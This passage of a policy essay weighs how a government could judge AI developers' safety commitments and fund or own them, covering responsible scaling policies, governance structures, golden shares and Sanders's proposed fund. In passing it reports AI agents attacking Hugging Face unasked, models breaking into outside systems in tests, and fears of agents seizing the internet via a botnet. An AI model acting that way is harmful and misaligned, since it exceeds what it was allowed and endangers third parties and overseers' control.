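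- A budget that does not rely on AI profits. Sanders also wants the public to own half of the leading AI companies, and One Thousand Means, a newsletter that supports his pause, warns that a government which paid for social programmes out of those shares would find it harder to slow the companies down.

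## How to judge whether a developer is committed to safety

A government that wants to fund careful AI developers must decide which ones qualify. All the leading companies say they care about safety, so a funder needs other evidence. It can ask whether a company kept its promises when doing so hurt its business, who can change those promises, and whether anyone outside the company has checked.

### Why safety-minded people founded AI companies

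OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory whose founders feared that a company under pressure to make money would develop powerful AI carelessly. When it needed far more money for computing, it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, capped investors' returns and left the non-profit's board in charge. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president for research, wrote most of its 2018 charter, which promised that OpenAI would stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that came close to building human-level AI first.

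Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reports that they wanted to put safety first from the beginning and thought a company could not lead on safety with theory and white papers alone. They responded to the failings they saw in one safety-minded company by founding another, which added a competitor at the frontier.

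### The race to the top

Amodei justifies adding Anthropic as another competitor by the "race to the top", in which recruits, and sometimes customers and the press, lead other companies to copy Anthropic's good practices. Rivals can also adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

There is some evidence that developers influence each other's safety practices. Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to correct its own answers against written principles, and Amodei says other companies have since adopted parts of it. Jan Leike, who helped lead safety work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic within weeks. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied safeguards to the abilities of its models, and OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind the next May. However,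 governments were also pressing for such policies, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write them, so nobody can say how much the companies were imitating Anthropic.

Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* suggests that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise a practice because they think the company wants them to, which gives its rivals a false idea of what recruits care about. He still thinks the hiring route usually has a good effect.

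Zvi's larger objection starts from Amodei's admission that being ahead also speeds up the field. Rivals copy the leader's speed as well as its safety practices. Amodei adds in a footnote that the race to the top also works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front. Zvi takes this as a reason not to lead, since a company in second place could set a good example and speed up the field less. Amodei replies by pointing to Anthropic's record, including times when it gave up revenue or part of its lead.

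### Promises that became expensive

Anthropic made its most important promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out safety levels, loosely modelled on those for biological laboratories, and committed the company to pause training if a model reached a new level before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic has revised the policy several times.

| Revision | What it weakened | What it strengthened |
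|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Allowed up to six months between full rounds of testing, instead of three | Defined more clearly which abilities call for stronger safeguards |
| May 2025 | Stopped requiring the third level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Came with the first use of third-level safeguards, on Claude Opus 4, before tests had shown that the model needed them |
| February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do | Added published safety goals and regular reports on risk |

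The February 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy matters most. Anthropic now grades itself against its "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", and Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* criticizes the company for replacing a rule that could have stopped a release with one that only documents it. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that promises to act alone no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that one company's pause does not make the world safer if the rest of the industry keeps moving fast. Many advocates of taking part would agree, but a promise that lapses when competitors speed up will lapse when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. By the time Senator Sanders asked Anthropic in August 2026 to keep its 2023 promise to pause, the company had already withdrawn it.

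OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already included similar exceptions in their policies. OpenAI's April 2025 policy allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 policy, the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt them. Competition can therefore lower safety standards as well as raise them, since each company's standard now depends partly on its least careful rival.

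Both Anthropic and OpenAI have held models back. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release early in 2026 because of its hacking ability. Amodei later wrote that the delay, from February to June, probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In August OpenAI said it would slow the development of Astra over similar concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Google did not delay in its best-known test. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing any safety report on it, and 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the promise it made in Seoul.

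Anthropic has also lost business over limits on how customers may use its models. In February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its other government work. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately and said it contained the same limits. This is good evidence that Anthropic will give up business to keep some promises, but refusing to sell a product for one purpose is different from refusing to build it.

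### The September 2026 call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

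His plan had three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and those countries would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this step lets others check Anthropic's work but does not slow the company down. The other two steps depended on rivals, and on the US government exempting the companies from competition law so they could discuss limits with one another.

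The other companies replied within hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right"; Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Of the three replies, Hassabis's committed his company to the least. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public until 2027, because 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment".

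Anthropic and OpenAI have since let evaluators in, though Zvi says the evaluators have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised. The White House has backed similar steps across the industry in an accord on superintelligence. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi reads the company's October prospectus as telling investors that the rest of the pacing plan had to involve the whole industry.

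On 30 November Anthropic slowed down somewhat on its own. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had postponed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It did so to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if that work is not finished. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It is also testing a rule against using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors until 14 days after training ends. Smaller research projects continue.

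OpenAI responded that day with a proposal rather than a delay. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic had also released models, including Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

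### Who can change a promise

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying it had lost confidence in him. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable shares, pressed for his return. He was reinstated five days later, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. The board had clear legal authority, but employees who could leave for a rival and investors who could pay them had more power.

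In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control. It gave up that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have opposed it. In October 2025 the commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, but the restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns. The attorneys general also obtained a promise that the foundation's safety committee could halt a release. Nearly the same people sat on both boards at the time, so the foundation may not be a very independent check on the company. OpenAI's legal commitments to the attorneys general are harder to change, because those officials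 can enforce them.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of shares that separate financial interest from control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the details.

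| Who holds the shares | What they can decide | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T, one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | Generally has no other vote |
| The seven co-founders (Class F, one share) | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the other directors | If most of them cannot agree, the share follows the public's vote; it lapses when fewer than three founders remain for 90 days |
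| Other employees (Class E) | Vote on a few special matters | Lapses with the founders' share |
| Public shareholders (Class A) | Up to 49.9% of ordinary votes | Lose whenever most of the founders oppose them |
| Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google (Class N) | No vote unless the law requires one | Gain votes if they sell to an unaffiliated buyer |

Suppose Amodei wanted to release a model that the trustees thought too dangerous. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust could not dismiss him directly. It could replace the directors it elects, and the new majority could then remove him or stop the release. The founders' 50.1% would not help them keep those directors. But Zvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. So if Anthropic's leaders disagree with the trustees, the final check on them may be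 their own staff. In 2023, OpenAI's employees had no special votes, but they decided the outcome in the chief executive's favor.

The trust's original design also let others override the trustees, but it gave that power to stockholders. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's designers and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says that a large enough majority of stockholders could do so and that the required majority was to grow over time. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. The founders' new votes protect the company from investors who want faster growth, but they also concentrate power in seven people who cannot easily be outvoted.

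The trustees' backgrounds also matter. Neil "Buddy" Shah runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty when the company filed. Zvi calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

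Being a public benefit corporation protects the public less than the name suggests. Experts told reporters that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the public purpose, so people harmed by an unsafe model cannot. The status lets directors choose safety over profit without breaking their duty to shareholders, but it doesn't require them to.

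**Google DeepMind.** Google bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal status, but Google ended those talks in 2021. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has no equivalent of OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust, and its two founders hold most of the votes. In February 2025 Google deleted from its AI principles a promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, and it needed no outside body's approval to do so. Google's advantage over the other two is that its advertising business can pay for AI research without new investors.

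### What outsiders can check

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay announced in November had happened. Nobody outside had seen the original date, and Anthropic alone will decide when its security is good enough to continue. Likewise, the 14-day rule exempts safety research, and the company decides which research qualifies.

Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a month before Amodei's announcement that the company had put off pretraining by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. For the same reason, a funder can give more weight to what a developer tells investors or regulators, who can punish a lie, than to what it writes in an essay. Even those statements can be incomplete. Zvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law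 and kept another for its own use.

People who resign can tell outsiders things that documents leave out. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that he had seen how hard it was, both for himself and within the organisation, to let values govern actions. The same week Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to show ads in ChatGPT. Jacob Coxon's departure in September drew far more attention. He had worked at both companies and accused them of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence.

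These resignations are credible because the people gave up very well-paid jobs, but each of them saw only part of a company. People who stay may agree with them about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied to Coxon that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. They disagreed about whether staying at a company makes that outcome less likely.

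A lack of public complaints from former employees is weak evidence that a developer is committed to safety. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and the company dropped the terms after journalists revealed them. A funder should therefore read a developer's exit agreements before drawing conclusions from former employees' silence.

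### Whether conscience and interest agree

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he writes, but objects that Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". In Karpf's view, every proposal in the pacing plan benefits Anthropic, and Anthropic can revise the proposals when they get in its way. Karpf thinks good intentions bend predictably under commercial pressure, and that an industry should not design its own regulation.

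Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. OpenAI did better on this test, at least for now, because it chose to wait. A speed limit on every company would tend to preserve the current order, with Anthropic first.

Amodei's second essay answers part of this. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he asks Congress to let officials block the training or release of unsafe models. He wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, at least four times as long as the wait Anthropic is testing on itself. He also wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that only wanted a lenient regulator would have little reason to ask for the last two.

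But Karpf's main point still holds if the reply is right. If nobody should rely on companies to regulate themselves, a funder should not rely on Amodei's good character either, and does not need to decide whether he is sincere. When a careful choice is also profitable, a funder cannot learn from it what the company would do if safety and profit conflicted. Only cases where the company gave something up for safety are informative, and the more valuable the company, the more it gives up by holding back. Delaying a model for a few months is weak evidence about whether a firm worth $1.5 trillion would give one up.

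### What should disqualify a developer

A funder should rule out a developer after one proven case of deceiving the public, a government or an evaluator about test results or incidents, because the funder's other evidence depends on the developer's honesty. The same should apply to a developer that suppresses an evaluator's unfavourable findings or punishes employees who report a danger.

A developer should also fail if it releases a model that breaches its own published limits, or rewrites a limit when a model is about to reach it. Anthropic made its May 2025 change days before releasing the first model subject to the stricter security standard. The company may have had good technical reasons, but a funder should not have to guess whether it did. The funder could refuse to accept any loosening within, say, 90 days of a release unless an independent examiner has agreed to it. Google's late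 safety report in 2025 would call for a warning, and a second late report would call for exclusion.

Overruling a safety body in order to go ahead should also disqualify a developer. This would apply if Anthropic's founders and employees overrode the trust to permit a release, or if OpenAI's directors ignored or dissolved the foundation's safety committee.

An accident should not disqualify a developer that reported it promptly and in full. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during tests, and a funder that excluded them for these incidents would give other developers a reason to hide their own.

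None of the three companies has yet made an irreversible commitment to put safety above profit. Anthropic has given the most evidence of accepting losses for the sake of restraint, though it has withdrawn its central promise. OpenAI's firmest commitments are the ones two attorneys general required. A government that funds a developer could obtain the same kind of commitment by writing the promises into the funding contract, with the right to take its money back if the developer breaks them.

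## Public money for developers that stay private

A government can write safety promises into a funding contract only if the developer wants the money. Since its stock-market listing, Anthropic has been rich enough to refuse a grant of a few hundred million dollars if it dislikes the conditions. How much a government can ask for depends on what it offers and how easily a developer could get the same thing elsewhere.

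### Five ways to pay

| Instrument | What the state pays | What it gets | What power it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant tied to safety work | Cash, usually in stages | Research or safeguards it has chosen | It can withhold the next payment, or reclaim earlier ones if the terms allow |
| Public computing time | Chips, electricity and staff | Research, and sometimes shares in return | It can limit what the company runs and cut off access |
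| Purchase contract | The price of a service | The service | It can insist on tests before it buys, or buy from somebody else |
| Loan or guarantee | Cash it expects back, or a promise to cover losses | Interest or a fee | It can set conditions, and can demand much more if the company cannot repay |
| Shares | The market price, an existing grant, or nothing | Part of any rise in the company's value | Votes, if the shares carry them |

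A company can offset a grant by cutting its own spending. A developer that receives $100 million for alignment research can cut its own alignment budget by the same amount and spend the savings on training. A funder can require the company to maintain its own spending, or it can fund work with little commercial value, such as publishing safety methods that rivals can use. Even so, $1 billion is only 0.1% of the value of a firm worth $1 trillion, so a grant of that size will pay for particular research but is unlikely to change how fast the company moves.

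Public computing time also frees a company's own chips for other work, but the state runs the machines and can switch them off. India gives its domestic developers public computing power and may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return (Kalash, 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). This kind of support suits small companies better than the leaders, which have huge data centres of their own. B Cavello of the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation, told *Mother Jones* that the public should instead demand that 20% of a data centre's capacity be set aside for public purposes.

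A state that buys from an AI company gains a customer's influence over it, but may not use that influence to promote safety. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon used it to try to loosen the company's limits. A ministry that runs its services on one company's model will also find it hard to stop buying. Kalash wants open tenders, and contracts that oblige a failing company to keep critical public services running and to leave its safety documents with a neutral third party.

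Loans and guarantees put the most public money at risk for the least visible cost. With a guarantee, the state promises to repay a company's lenders if the company cannot. The state spends nothing at signing, and the company can borrow more cheaply. But the state bears the loss if the company fails, so it has a reason to keep the company alive. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested government rescue funds in late 2025 and quickly withdrew the idea. Altman said that the market should deal with any failure. Yet OpenAI had also written to the White House asking for grants, loans or loan guarantees to expand industrial capacity. Lenders gain power when a borrower struggles. The US Energy Department acquired most of its company stakes by renegotiating old loans and adding warrants, which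 are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, according to Jefferies' *When Washington Takes a Stake*.

### Intel and US Steel

The Trump administration has increasingly chosen to take shares in companies. By July 2026 it had put about $26.7 billion into 30 such deals, according to *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026). The largest is with the chipmaker Intel.

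In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each. The $8.9 billion total was money it had already awarded to Intel. According to Intel, $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military. The government got no board seat and no right to information, and it promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. In return for the shares, it also gave up its right to reclaim, or share the profits from, another $2.2 billion in grants that it had already paid.

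One term kept an earlier condition in the form of a warrant. The government may buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. This raises the cost to Intel's other shareholders of a sale that the government wants to prevent. A government could use a similar warrant for safety, which would take effect if a developer broke one of its published limits.

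The government has almost no formal say in how Intel is run. But in August 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called Lutnick before announcing a $15 billion share sale, and Lutnick approved, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026). A year earlier Trump had publicly demanded that Tan resign. A shareholder, Richard Paisner, is suing Intel's board and the Commerce Department over the original deal. TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) reports that the court papers suggest Intel had no chance to bargain over the stake. A Los Angeles Times column, *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), reads the papers as evidence of a threat made on Trump's behalf. A state can thus influence a company through a passive stake, but it does so in private calls that neither courts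 nor voters can easily check.

The government has more formal power over US Steel, and it paid nothing for that power. Japan's Nippon Steel needed the government's permission to buy the company. President Biden refused in January 2025, and Trump agreed that June on condition that the government receive a golden share. *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) lists the decisions the government can block, including cuts to promised investment, moving production or jobs abroad, and closing some plants. The government also chooses one director. The share pays no dividends and has no other votes.

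The president's power over the company is unusually personal. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) stated that he holds the share himself, and gave its vetoes and board seat to two Commerce Department officials. S&P Global reports that the veto belongs to Trump or his designee while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments at other times.

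A year after the deal, Lutnick said the share had affected the company's decisions "a little bit" and described the government's approach as "noses in, fingers out", according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*. The company's chief executive, David Burritt, disputed Trump's claim to have vetoed the closure of its Granite City plant, but agreed that he would need approval to close a plant in future (CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*). An unused veto can still change what a company does, because managers may not propose what they expect the government to refuse. The share also complicated wage talks at US Steel and its competitor Cleveland-Cliffs, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026).

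A government's golden share in an AI developer could cover releasing a model above an agreed level of danger, weakening a safety policy, and transferring model weights abroad. The developer would have little reason to grant one unless it needed something from the government, as Nippon Steel did.

### The proposals of 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including people who own no shares, a stake in the growth that AI brings. The fund could hold a range of long-term investments and pay the returns directly to the public. OpenAI calls the ideas in its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) "intentionally early and exploratory".

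By July OpenAI had suggested that it and other leading American AI companies each give the government 5% of their shares, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026). At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, its 5% would be worth about $42.6 billion. The shares would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil wealth. The talks were at an early stage, and Congress might have to approve any deal. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, estimate that 5% stakes in Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI would together be worth about $800 billion.

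Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration as of July, according to a source quoted by Reuters. In October it announced that it would put 5% of its shares into its own fund if stockholders approve. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* explains that the fund will be a limited-liability company, which has to disclose less than a charitable foundation and does not have to give away a minimum amount. The public would get donations that Anthropic chooses, but no votes. Also in October, Trump told TIME that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

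Senator Sanders has proposed taking ten times the share that OpenAI offered. He introduced his bill on 18 June 2026, shortly after Altman asked to meet him about public ownership. Its summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a one-time tax of 50% of a company's shares, paid in shares. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, and to smaller ones once they reached that size. A company that also has other businesses, as Google does, would have 90 days to separate them, so the public would own half of the AI business only.

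A commission of seven would manage the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list that Congress drew up, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. One seat would go to an expert in AI safety. The commissioners could use their votes to block company decisions that they thought would hurt the public, and Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, also promised the government equal representation on company boards. The fund could not bail out AI companies, and it would pay out 5% of its value each year. Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, expected the fund to be worth $7 trillion, which would make the payment $350 billion a year, or slightly more than $1,000 for each American.

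Both plans would move existing shares from their owners to the public without giving developers any money. A careful company would still have to raise capital from investors who want growth, and would face the commercial pressure that public funding was supposed to relieve. OpenAI's plan would mainly change who receives the gains, while Sanders's would also change who votes the shares.

### What a stake buys

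In a firm valued at $1 trillion, a 5% stake is worth $50 billion and a 50% stake $500 billion. If each share has one vote, the larger stake would let the state block any ordinary motion, though not pass one alone. But many technology founders keep special shares with extra votes. At Anthropic, the founders' share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, leaving 49.9% for all the other owners.

| Stake in ordinary shares | Value | Votes if every share has one | Votes if the founders keep 50.1% |
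|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 billion | 5% | About 2.5% |
| 50% | $500 billion | 50% | About 25% |
| 100% | $1 trillion | 100% | 49.9% |

A government could spend the full trillion on ordinary shares in such a firm, and the founders could still outvote it whenever they agreed with each other. It would do better to negotiate vetoes over specific decisions, because these do not depend on how many shares it holds.

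Sanders's bill would deal with part of this problem by taking equity "in exact proportion" to what is outstanding. That appears to mean half of every class of share, including special ones that ordinary buyers can't get. It is unclear how the Treasury would take half of a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes.

The fund would also struggle to keep its 50% holding. OpenAI and Anthropic spend more cash than they earn and have little to pay out to shareholders. To distribute 5% of the fund's value a year, the commission might have to sell 5% of its shares in them every year. That would reduce its holding to 47.5% after one year, too little to block a motion alone, and to about 30% after ten. New share issues would shrink it further, as Intel's share sale did to the government's 9.9% stake.

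### The state as owner, customer and regulator

Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal government that owns part of an AI company cannot regulate it neutrally. He notes that the same government buys from these companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) applies the point to safety, since the government would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model.

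A stake could also distort the government's decisions about the company's competitors. Suppose the government had owned 5% of OpenAI in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. OpenAI stood to gain customers from the order, so nobody could have been sure that it was only about security. Officials' private holdings raise similar doubts. Roytburg reports that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March, months after the government's stake sent the price up. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says that his children manage the assets in a trust.

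Defenders of public stakes can reply that the state already has an interest in company profits because it taxes them, at 21% in the United States, so a 5% shareholding adds less to that interest than it seems to. But the tax treats competitors alike, whereas a stake in one company rewards the government for favouring it. Equal stakes in all the leading developers, as OpenAI suggested, would reduce that problem, though the state would still gain from protecting them against newcomers and from the growth of the whole industry.

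Kalash proposes a fund kept legally separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended, and it would have no power over what models may output. It would either have no board seats or give them to independent trustees with a narrow financial duty. Laws that apply to every company would set the safety rules, and independent regulators and courts would enforce them.

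Such a fund would remove the most direct conflict of interest, because the official deciding whether to stop a model would not manage the shares. But it would give up the power that Sanders wants. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, think that the main question about public shares is whether people will get a meaningful say in how a few companies remake work and public debate, and that a fund without votes therefore misses the purpose of owning shares. They point to European companies with public owners, such as Volkswagen and Renault.

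Shareholder votes are a poor tool for safety. Shareholders vote a few times a year on broad matters such as directors and mergers, while a dangerous training run may need a decision within hours. A state could keep its shares in a passive fund and let a separate body veto a short list of decisions, which would be clearer and quicker. The state could then also sell the shares more easily without losing its safety powers.

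### Expropriation

Free-market critics object more to the government taking part of the companies than to the conflict of interest. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* rejects Sanders's argument that the public deserves half of the AI companies because the companies trained their models on everybody's books, songs and conversations. It argues that every inventor uses earlier work and that "influence does not create ownership". DeHaven adds that the funds in Norway and Alaska came from resources their governments already owned or controlled.

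Sanders can point out that Altman himself has described the models as trained on humanity's collective knowledge. The proposal also seems popular, as One Thousand Means cites a Verasight poll in which 69% of Americans supported taking half of AI companies' stock for the public. Neither point settles how much the companies owe, or whether writers and artists have a better claim to be paid than the public as a whole. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes but not for ordinary taxes, so courts would probably have to decide whether a one-time demand for half the shares is a taking or a tax.

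The bill also faces practical objections. A start-up whose AI sales reached $200 million would owe half its shares, so founders would have a strong reason to keep sales just below that figure or to start the company abroad. The bill's rules against moving overseas cover companies that leave but keep their American managers or most of their owners, but they would do less about companies founded abroad. Reason also doubts that legislators can tell which companies will last, noting that teenagers' use of Facebook fell from 71% to 32% in about eight years, while politicians were calling for Washington to treat the company as a utility.

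Kalash suggests a bargain that avoids most of these objections. A state would receive a claim on a company only in exchange for public support, such as computing power, energy or research money. A company that wanted no public support would owe nothing, but the state would gain no power over it. That would be a serious gap if the most reckless developer also needed the least help.

### Whether a state paid by AI would slow it down

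The most important safety problem with Sanders's plan, which One Thousand Means raised, is that he wants people to be able to slow AI down but would also fund direct payments, health care and housing from the companies' value. If the fund reached $7 trillion and a pause then halved share prices, the yearly payment would drop from about $1,000 a person to $500. Politicians who voted for the pause would have to explain the cut to everyone who received the money.

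The commission would face the same choice, since the bill requires it to pursue both public safety and financial solvency. Hill and Menke, who support a fund, calculate that maintaining Social Security benefits alone would take another $2.6 trillion by 2032. A government that short of money would want its shares to rise, whatever the commission's legal duties.

Ring-fencing does not solve this problem, because a minister with no control over the fund still has to face voters who rely on it for part of their income. Diversification would help more. Norway invests its oil money in shares and bonds abroad, and the returns now contribute more to its budget than oil does, according to Hill and Menke. An AI fund could likewise sell AI shares and buy a broad mix of other assets, as OpenAI's proposal would allow. But the fund would lose a vote with each share it sold, so it would have to choose between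 depending less on AI and having more say over it.

A government could limit the dependence in other ways. It could save the payments until the fund was large and diversified, or spend them only on one-off projects that a later government could end without cutting anyone's income. Before the first payment goes out, it could also pass the law that allows a pause. One Thousand Means supports redistribution but would put governing the technology first.

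Cavello worries instead that owning shares means giving up on other kinds of regulation and settling for being "passengers on this ride". That phrase fits OpenAI's 5% much better than a stake with half the votes, which would give its holder considerable influence over the company.

### Buying when prices can fall by half

Shares in AI-related companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and so did the government's stake in Intel. The stake was worth about $61 billion on 22 June and about $24 billion on 6 November, according to Phillips (2026) in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*. Intel fell 29% on one day at the end of October, its worst day since 1974, and the government lost about $12 billion, according to The Washington Post's *The trouble with the US government holding Intel stock* (2026). The stake was still worth more than twice the $8.9 billion paid for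 it, because the government had bought before the shares rose.

A government that buys near a peak has no such cushion. If it paid $50 billion for 5% of the trillion-dollar firm and the shares then fell by 60%, as Intel's did, its stake would be worth $20 billion. The $30 billion loss is more than 300 times the yearly budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. That is a large sum to risk on a stake that brings little or no control, especially when the same money could pay for testing. The US government has also lost money on shares before, when it put nearly $50 billion into General Motors during the financial crisis for about 60% of the company. It eventually lost roughly $10 billion, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

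Sanders's fund would pay nothing for its shares, so his office is right that the state could not lose the purchase price. But the fund's half of the trillion-dollar firm would yield $25 billion a year at the start and only $10 billion after a 60% fall in the firm's value. His office made its $7 trillion estimate four days before Intel's record close.

Low prices can help a public buyer that has waited. After the same fall, $50 billion would buy 12.5% of the firm instead of 5%, and a developer that could no longer raise money easily might accept safety conditions it would have refused a year earlier. It might also ask for a rescue. The Decoder warns that a government that already owns shares has its own reason to agree, and Kalash wants the terms of any public support to rule out an automatic rescue from the start.

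Congress attached a special inspector general and an oversight panel to its $700 billion rescue fund in 2008, although the inspector told Congress in 2009 that taxpayers still were not learning what the recipients did with the money. The government's current stakes in companies have no such inspector and no complete public list, and Roytburg found that only one of the agencies holding them has clear legal authority to own shares.

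## Publicly owned and multinational developers

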